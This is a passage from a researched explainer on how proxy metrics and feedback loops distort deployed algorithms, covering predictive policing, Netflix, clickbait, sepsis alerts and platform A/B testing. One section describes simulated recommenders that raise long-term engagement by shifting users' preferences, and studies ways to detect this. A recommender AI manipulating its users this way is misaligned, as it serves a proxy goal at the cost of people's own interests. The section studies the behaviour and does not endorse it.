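The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. Critics also objected to the choice of drug crimes, which PredPol said it did not forecast. Isaac answers that the health survey gave a rare independent measure to compare with police records. He adds that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crimes among the company's predictions in emails to San Francisco police.

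Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day a police department draws a ball, sends its officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The researchers consider the system fair if it eventually divides patrols in proportion to crime.

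If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably produce an equal split of patrols. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division is equally likely, and the result depends on what the officer happens to find early on. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols should be split about 48% to 52%, but in the very long run the urn sends all of them to B. Each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B. With rates so close, the shift would be slow.

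The researchers also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model moved towards sending all of them there. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they can enter the records without a patrol. When the researchers gave these crimes the same weight as crimes found by officers, the error shrank but did not disappear.

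*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found less cause for concern in a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose twenty small areas for officers to patrol. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas, but much more crime occurred there, so arrests per crime were similar or lower.

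PredPol's founders ran the study, as The Markup notes, and compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had their own biases. The study could not show whether arrests under both methods were fair. It also alternated the two methods within the same divisions for less than a year, which makes a slowly growing feedback loop hard to detect. Still, its result fits the urn model. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, whereas the Oakland simulation used drug crimes, which police mostly have to find. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from crimes where officers have more discretion.

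### Better recommendations spread viewing at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, found that viewing on Netflix broadened as its recommender improved, the opposite of what the simulations might suggest for a large service. About 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations. In a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million people in early 2025, one group of subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender while another received every improvement as it came out.

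The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all titles' shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

In the two-article example, the index is 0.50 when clicks are split 36 to 35 and 0.76 when split 61 to 10. At Netflix, the improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. The most popular 5% of titles lost share to moderately popular ones, while the share of the least popular half hardly changed.

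In Aridor and colleagues' explanation, a recommender suggests a hit when it cannot predict whether a viewer would like a less familiar film. A better model learns more from the same viewing records, so it defaults to hits less often. Moderately popular titles gain because they have enough viewers to learn from but do not yet reach everyone who would enjoy them. The least popular titles still generate too little data, so exposure bias remains strongest for these titles, which it does the most to keep unknown.

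Viewing hours also rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%, so users did not ignore the less popular suggestions. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but these fell slightly as a share of what they played. The researchers think this may be because people play their favourites first, so the extra titles appealed to them less.

The researchers all worked for Netflix, but their experiment is far larger and more realistic than any of the simulations. It is evidence against the idea that greater accuracy must narrow what people watch, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' model. It does not refute the simulations, because it compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, and both could draw on viewing that earlier recommendations had shaped. It therefore does not show whether either recommender concentrates viewing more than having none would.

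### Relabelling, exploring and weighting

When a model is trained on the wrong label, the label has to be replaced. This can be very effective, as in the health-care case, where the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process. But someone has to know the field well enough to choose a better measure, and the new one may serve another goal less well. The model that predicted chronic conditions identified patients who accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The new label is also still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so it may repeat part of the original error.

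Relabelling does not help with items that users never see. A system can collect data on those items by exploring, which means sometimes showing an item that is not predicted to do best. If it gave the trailing article 10 of the 100 views, the counts would end at about 56 to 15, but both articles would have a click rate of around 50% on the new views. Ten views are too few for a reliable comparison, but they provide some evidence.

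Exploration gives users worse results in the short term. Suppose they click on 50% of the posts a feed ranks highest and on 20% of random ones. If the feed gives a tenth of its views to random posts, clicks per 100 views fall from 50 to 47. In other fields the harm is more serious. A police force would have to send officers to areas where it expects little crime, and a hospital would have to give some programme places to patients who seem to need them less.

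Records from a system that explores are still lopsided, but an analyst who knows how likely each observation was can correct them. The method is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which comes from survey statistics. Let pᵢ be the chance that the system shows an item to person i. Let oᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person would click on seeing it. Among N people, the estimated click rate is

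$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,y_i}{p_i}$$

On average, oᵢ equals pᵢ, so the two cancel and the estimate is correct.

For example, suppose a film has 100 likely fans and 100 other viewers. If they saw it recommended, 80% of the fans would click and 20% of the others. The true rate is therefore 50%. The recommender shows the film to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and gets 72 clicks from fans and 2 from the others. The raw rate is 74 clicks from 100 views, or 74%. Weighting gives

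$$\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{72}{0.9} + \frac{2}{0.1}\right) = \frac{80+20}{200} = 50\%$$

Weighting makes the estimate less stable. Each click from the second group counts ten times, so a third click there would raise the estimate to 55%, while an extra click from a fan would raise it by only about 0.6 points. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. If the recommender never showed the film to the second group, p would be zero and no weight could make up for the missing data. Weighting therefore depends on exploration, and on the platform recording what it showed and with what probability. In a preliminary test in their simulations, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both make users better off and make their choices less uniform.

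Ensign and colleagues use a version of the method that discards records instead of weighting them. Suppose police go to area A on 90 days and to area B on 10, and find one crime a day in each. The raw record then shows 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department randomly drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, about 9 remain from each. The correction is easy to add to existing software because it changes only the input, but in this example it discards about 82 of the 100 records.

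With this correction, the simulated patrols in Oakland settled around the right proportions, although patrols based on PredPol's formula remained noisy. The result assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever the department sends them. The correction accounts for how often officers go to an area but not for how quick they are to stop and search people there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if officers behave differently in different areas.

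## What changes once a system is in use

Even a proxy that works well in tests can fail after launch, because the launch itself changes the conditions that held during testing. Creators begin to make what ranks well, and predictions affect the behaviour they forecast. A buyer may also install a system somewhere unlike the place where its developer built it.

### Creators choose between quality and clickbait

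A test on past posts takes the supply of posts as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, instead treat the supply as the result of a game between creators. Two or more creators each make one post, and each decides how much quality, q, and how much bait, b, to put into it. Bait might be a misleading headline or deliberate offensiveness. In one version of the model,

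$$\text{score} = q + b, \qquad \text{value to the user} = a + q - \frac{b}{t}, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma b$$

Here *a* is the value to the user of a post made without effort, *t* is the user's tolerance for bait, and *γ* is the effort needed to add a unit of bait. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort and *γ* is always below 1, so bait raises the score with less effort than quality does, but it makes the post worse for the user.

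The creators choose at the same time. A user then arrives, and the platform shows the highest-scoring post that is worth at least zero to that user. Its creator earns 1. The other creators earn nothing but still bear the cost of their posts.

In a Nash equilibrium, no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose there are two creators, a and t are both 1, and adding bait takes no effort. Each creator adds bait until the post is worth exactly zero to the user, since more would drive the user away and less would lower the post's score without benefiting the creator. A post of quality q therefore carries q + 1 units of bait. The creators then compete on quality, which each chooses uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A creator's chance of winning then equals the effort the post takes, so every level of quality in that range gives the same payoff.

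The table compares this outcome with other ways of ranking, using the same invented numbers.

| How the platform ranks | Cost of bait (γ) | Average quality of the post shown | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

When the platform picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a post's chance of being shown, so creators make no effort and the user gets a post worth 1. Ranking by engagement gives the user less. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this always happens in this version of the model if all users have the same tolerance and an effortless post has some value to them. If an effortless post has no value, users end up with zero under either method. With two groups of users who have different tolerances, engagement ranking can do better or worse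 than random selection. In the examples where it does better, the groups are fairly similar.

When bait takes more effort to make, the quality of what users see falls, from 0.67 to 0.14 in the table. Creators still use bait because it takes less effort than quality, but the effort they put into it leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. This runs against the usual worry about published weights like X's. But in the example, users gain nothing from the extra quality because it only offsets the extra bait.

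Engagement ranking can also hurt the platform. If users' tolerances vary widely, each creator does best to aim at one small group, and invests little because winning that group brings little gain. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, even though it maximises engagement for any fixed set of posts. This does not happen when all users are alike.

The model predicts that posts with more bait will also tend to have more quality, because users would refuse posts that had bait without quality. Immorlica and colleagues tested this using Milli and colleagues' survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They used the anger of a post's author as the measure of bait and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality,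 since people may like an angry post because they share the anger.

### Reply girls and the supply of posts

Users in the model can tell what a post is worth before they open it, but much real clickbait works because real users can't. YouTube's "reply girls" posted responses to popular videos and copied the originals' tags so that YouTube would recommend their videos alongside. They drew clicks with thumbnails that showed their cleavage, though the videos often had little to do with the originals. Cristos Goodrow, then an engineering director at YouTube, gave another example in an interview with WNYC Studios, in which the thumbnail showed a boxer's knockout but the video was just somebody talking about the fight.

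Once creators chose tags and thumbnails to suit the recommender, tags and clicks became less useful evidence of what a video was about and whether people wanted it. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time made misleading thumbnails less rewarding. Goodrow said the reply girls were not the only reason for the change, which YouTube had been working on since the previous year.

The new target also changed which tricks worked. Immorlica and colleagues show that their model applies to watch time too, where the trick is "moreish" content that keeps people watching after they have had enough.

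In a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" for messages. The ranking rewards some posts, people learn from this what spreads, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this could do serious harm even if experiments find that ranked feeds have little or no effect on their readers' beliefs.

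The argument is right that such experiments can miss ranking's effect on what people post. Suppose years of ranking had raised the share of hostile posts on a platform from 10% to 15%. If an experiment then gave half its participants a chronological feed, both groups would still see posts drawn from the same, more hostile supply, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the increase. The commentary doesn't measure how large any such increase has been. The best evidence that creators respond to ranking at all comes from cases like the reply girls, and the publishers and parties that adapted to Facebook's 2018 change.

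### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can alter behaviour even if nobody is trying to game it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This differs from the feedback in the Oakland simulation, where patrols changed how much drug crime the police recorded but not how much took place.

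Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on one data point, Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it helps to produce:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Operators usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each new model minimises the error on data that arose under the previous one:

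$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

If retraining returns the same model, it has reached a *stable point*. That model is the best one for the data its use produces, but a different model might make smaller errors on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a feed. Suppose half the users are football fans. The feed predicts that a fan will click on a football post with probability 0.5 + θ, and it places the post more prominently when the prediction is higher. More prominent posts get more clicks, so the real probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the other half of users, the prediction is 0.5 − θ and the real probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

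A model trained without this effect would predict that fans click 70% of the time. Once the feed acts on that prediction, they click 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the click rate to 74.8%, and so on until both reach 75%.

| Model | Predicted clicks by fans | Actual clicks by fans | Performative risk (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
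| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The last model has the lowest error even though it overestimates fans' click rate by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggerated predictions push fans closer to always clicking and everyone else closer to never clicking, which makes both groups easier to predict. Retraining does not find this model because each round treats the latest behaviour as fixed. The model is best only in the sense of having the lowest prediction error, and users may be no better off for being more predictable.

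In this example the stable point is nearly as good as the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close under certain conditions, chiefly that the error function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a clear minimum) and that a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Retraining also converges quickly if the data respond weakly enough, but otherwise it may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable points end up at the model with the highest performative risk. An operator would see no reason to retrain, because the predictions would match the data.

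The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that penalising large changes from one model to the next can help retraining stabilise. But the resulting model may not be a good one. To find out, the operator has to learn how people respond to different models, for example by trying several on randomly chosen groups.

### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

In the football example, the feed affects users by accident. A recommender that aims at long-term engagement could increase it by changing what users want. Suppose a feed shows a user one post a day for 100 days. The user clicks on gardening posts 50% of the time. The user clicks on political posts 40% of the time at first, but after 20 days of them the user's interest grows and the rate rises to 70%. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click always shows gardening and gets 50 clicks on average,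 while one that maximizes clicks over all 100 days always shows politics and gets 64 (20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.7).

In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They showed that an incentive to cause such changes can appear even when each model is trained only to make good immediate predictions. Their simulated recommender was trained with an outer loop that compared several versions and copied the more successful ones. When the outer loop was strong enough, the recommender improved its results partly by changing the simulated users.

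In the gardening example, a team that kept whichever version got the most clicks over 100 days would act as the outer loop. The team would choose the version that favoured politics, even if nobody had designed that version to change anyone's interests. In a two-week test, the gardening version would win by 7 clicks to 5.6, so judging a feed by longer-term engagement can strengthen the incentive to change its users.

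In a 2022 paper, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check for this before launch. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then compared the predicted shifts with ones considered safe, such as those that would have happened without the recommender's interference. In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalising shifts outside the safe range avoided this while still producing engagement. To use the method, someone must decide which shifts count as safe, which is hard when recommended content has already partly formed people's interests.

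Both papers used simulated users, so neither shows that a live recommender has gained in this way. The systems with the clearest incentive use reinforcement learning to plan over many steps, and De Pasquale and colleagues describe these as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. There is evidence that a live feed changes people, such as lasting changes in whom X users follow, but a researcher would also have to show that the system came to favour certain posts because of the changes they caused.

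### A sepsis model outside the hospitals that built it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

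Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays (7%). The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already noticed, since it caught 183 cases in which they had not given antibiotics in time.

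A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. The Michigan team found 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Part of this gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not what matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as an input.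 Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a high score may follow from their decision. The Michigan test excluded scores that came after doctors had intervened.

A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model would therefore be less useful at hospitals with more need of a warning system.

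A setting can also change while a model is in use. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the third week after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, and those who remained were sicker on average. The smaller patient count alone would have raised the share to only 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The study did not check how many alerts were correct. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

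### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version came out in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site.

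It still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against using scores at that stage, so the study left these patients out.

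In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the result also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient or each prediction. They tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86. But for patients with sepsis, this method uses only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, so it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. When they evaluated predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

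Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm muted later alerts when sepsis was close. Local tuning would probably improve these figures. Even so, nurses deal with alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to what staff experience.

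Sepsis alerts can be performative too. The consensus definition counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction correct. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alert counts as a false one. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. At the Boston hospitals the new version ran silently, so its scores could not influence doctors.

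By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the better predictions had reduced deaths.

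## How short tests and business goals decide what is launched

A feed's ranking score decides what one person sees on one visit. The company that runs the feed also decides, more slowly, which product changes to keep. Its teams try each proposed change on some users and launch those that improve a chosen metric. This second loop of optimisation can pull the product towards a proxy even if the ranking formula doesn't include it. For example, if a company keeps every change that raises clicks in a two-week test, its feed will gradually become optimised for short-term clicks.

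*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. The paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year, and Meta runs hundreds of thousands. Tests typically last between three days and three months, and most take two weeks or less. But the companies judge their business by the quarter or the year, so a team may have to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to guess how many people will use the product daily in six months.

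Longer tests would not fully solve this. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, points out that a subscription service can see who has cancelled by the end of a test, but that most changes affect cancellations too little to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

people, where τ is the size of the effect and σ² is the variance between users. Suppose that 90% of subscribers stay each month and a better recommender raises this to 90.1%. Detecting the difference takes about 1.4 million people in each group. Suppose the same change adds 1% to viewing time, and the standard deviation of viewing time equals its average. Then about 157,000 people are enough. A team that can't get millions of users for every test will probably decide on viewing time.

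### Surrogates that mislead

A *surrogate* is a short-run measure that people use to estimate an effect on a later outcome. The simplest surrogate for daily use over six months is daily use in the first week. Companies can also combine several early measures in a model that predicts the later outcome. Statisticians call this prediction a surrogate index.

Medicine has used surrogates for much longer, sometimes with harmful results. Irregular heartbeats are associated with deaths from heart disease, so regulators approved drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drugs increased deaths, as *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* recounts. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the same case to define the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better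 surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. All three apply to feeds.

- Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Clickbait may raise clicks while wearing down users' trust.
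- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? People with plenty of free time click more and also stay longer, so extra clicks may not make anyone stay.
- Could the treatment move the surrogate for one set of people when the outcome depends on it for another? Suppose a change leads 80 heavy users to click once more a day and 20 occasional users to click twice less. Average clicks rise by 0.4. If the heavy users would have come back anyway and the occasional users come back less when they find less to click on, the change loses users.

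Companies can use past experiments to learn which early measures predict lasting effects, but chance differences between groups can mislead them too. If a treatment group happens to contain more keen users, its early clicks and its later use will both look high. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this is why early and later effects are strongly related even in placebo experiments, which analysts make by reshuffling who counts as treated. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other, so that the same chance difference can't raise both.

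Chou recommends basing launch decisions on a weighted average of the effect on the proxy and the effect on the real goal, with more weight on the goal in larger tests. With the values in Chou's simulation, the proxy's weight is 0.93 when each group has 1,000 people and 0.11 when each has 20,000. Netflix, where Chou works, also checks launch rules against its past tests. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company tried a new proxy on 123 of them before adopting it.

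### Most short tests point the right way

Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They thought the published literature overstates such reversals because they are interesting. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, but found none.

The best public numbers come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared decisions after 14 days with decisions after 63 days for 1,098 versions of its recommender. The early decision used a model that predicted each member's 63-day average from the first two weeks:

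$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14}\hat\beta_t\,Y_{it}$$

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome for member i on day t. The two decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions the early rule would have launched, 79% also passed after 63 days. The early rule caught 65% of all the versions that passed after 63 days. These percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions.

| | Launch after 63 days | No launch after 63 days |
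|---|---|---|
| Launch after 14 days | 62 | 16 |
| No launch after 14 days | 34 | 888 |

Most versions make no detectable difference, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with about 90% of the later decisions. The early rule never picked a version that proved significantly harmful after 63 days, which is more reassuring than its agreement with later decisions. Its main fault was missing good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for these misses, and shorter tests leave room for the extra ones.

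The study is limited as evidence about long-run effects. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so some agreement between the two is built in. Some known reversals also took longer than two months to appear. And because both decisions used the same outcome, their agreement doesn't show whether members valued what they watched.

Effects can also grow or shrink a lot without changing sign. When Pinterest began showing badges to bring people back, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half its lasting effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of it.

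### Where reversals cluster

The workshop identified three kinds of change for which reversals are more common. One is heavy monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing on services such as Airbnb, where guests book at very different times before a stay, so a short test captures only some of the bookings. The third is any change to signals of content quality or relevance, which matters most for feeds.

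| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications | Use fell | Use higher after a year |

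A team that decided after a few weeks would have made the wrong decision in all three cases. In Facebook's first experiment, most of the effect came from switching off the terms that pushed down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist to show advertisements. In a month's data, clickbait looked good for the company. In the notifications test, Facebook staff suspected that satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they let the test run for a year. Usage started "inching back up", according to a company post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces.

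Early figures can mislead about quality. When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse for some users, those users at first put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task. They gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone who counted searches as a sign of interest would have mistaken the early response for an improvement.

Outsiders can't check most of these cases in detail. The one-month Facebook figure comes from a leaked document, the two-year result from a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures from one of its executives. The view that reversals are rare also rests partly on private experience, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop a test early if its results are very good or very bad, so the tests that run long enough to reveal a reversal aren't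 representative of tests in general.

Reversals that are rare overall can still do lasting damage if they all bias decisions in the same way. A company might make the right decision on 95% of its tests and still reject nearly every improvement in quality, because such improvements tend to reduce engagement in the first weeks. Over hundreds of launches, the product would drift towards clickbait.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when teams try to raise it, which is Goodhart's law applied to launch decisions. One workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before.

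### What a long holdout can and cannot detect

The most direct solution is a long holdout. Sigerson and colleagues conclude there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

A few such tests are enough to check whether a surrogate works. Building one from experiments alone takes many more, at least as many long tests as the surrogate has components. The tests must also resemble the decision at hand, because a surrogate that worked for notifications may be misleading for ranking. During a long holdout, engineers have to maintain an old version of the product and some users go without improvements. Companies often save money by withholding a batch of changes from one group, but then they can't easily tell which change caused an effect.

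Holdouts also miss some effects however long they run. Like the chronological-feed experiments, they miss changes in what people post, because both groups see content from the same pool of posts. They also miss effects on people who don't use the platform, such as the target of a false rumour, because those people are in neither group.

Some harms to users also don't show up in usage data, so a company would have to survey users to find them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad survey measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 survey answers in each group. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference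 in general well-being.

An average effect near zero may hide serious harm to a few people. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 tests with public data from a short-video app. Early clicks gave the right overall decision in 97% of the tests, but in 68% of the comparisons for separate user groups, they pointed the opposite way from the overall long-run effect. Much of this may be noise, since the data covered only about 7,000 users, but it is still a good reason to check vulnerable groups separately.

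### A bad proxy or a conflict of interest

Better surrogates and longer holdouts help a company that is mistaken about the long-run effects of what it launches. Critics object that the company may not be mistaken, because it wants growth and gets it, while users or society are harmed. The long-run outcomes that Sigerson and colleagues want to predict are business outcomes, which gives this objection some support.

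The objection does not fit the reversals above. Facebook's users were less active after two years without the quality terms, so trusting the first month's results would have hurt the company. The objection better fits an internal slideshow, described by Gizmodo, in which Facebook employees found that ranking had increased time spent but fostered worse friendships. A long test that measures both use and what users say can help tell the explanations apart.

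| Long-run effect of raising the proxy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People use the product less and are less satisfied | Bad proxy, which harms the company too |
| People use it more but are less satisfied | Conflict between the company and its users |
| People use it more and are satisfied, but others suffer | Conflict between the company and society |

These patterns show whose interests diverge, but not what the company knew or intended. The best evidence of that is what the company does after learning of a harm. A remedy that doesn't hurt the business is weak evidence. Facebook lost no activity when it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, so even a company that cared only about growth could have done it.

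Decisions about changes that help users but permanently reduce use are much more revealing. Facebook's reluctance to extend its fix for reshares if that reduced "meaningful social interactions" too much looks like one of these, but it is hard to interpret because the metric was supposed to capture healthy use, so some staff may have believed they were protecting users. A full record of such decisions, with the expected benefit and measured loss of use for each change, would be far better evidence than a single case. If a company consistently turned down large benefits to users because of small losses in use, a bad proxy would no longer be a plausible explanation.

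What a company chooses to measure is also evidence of its priorities. If it tests a safety feature by measuring only time spent and revenue, it can learn how much of each it would lose, but not whether the feature works.

### TikTok's withheld safeguard

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about a safeguard the company had developed to stop its algorithm from repeatedly recommending potentially harmful videos, on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to do this. It did not disclose that it was withholding the safeguard from a control group of about 10% of its American users, or roughly 15 million people, including minors.

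TikTok handed over the document in litigation and a court has sealed it, so the public knows it only through quotations. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes its description of the choice as a "delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

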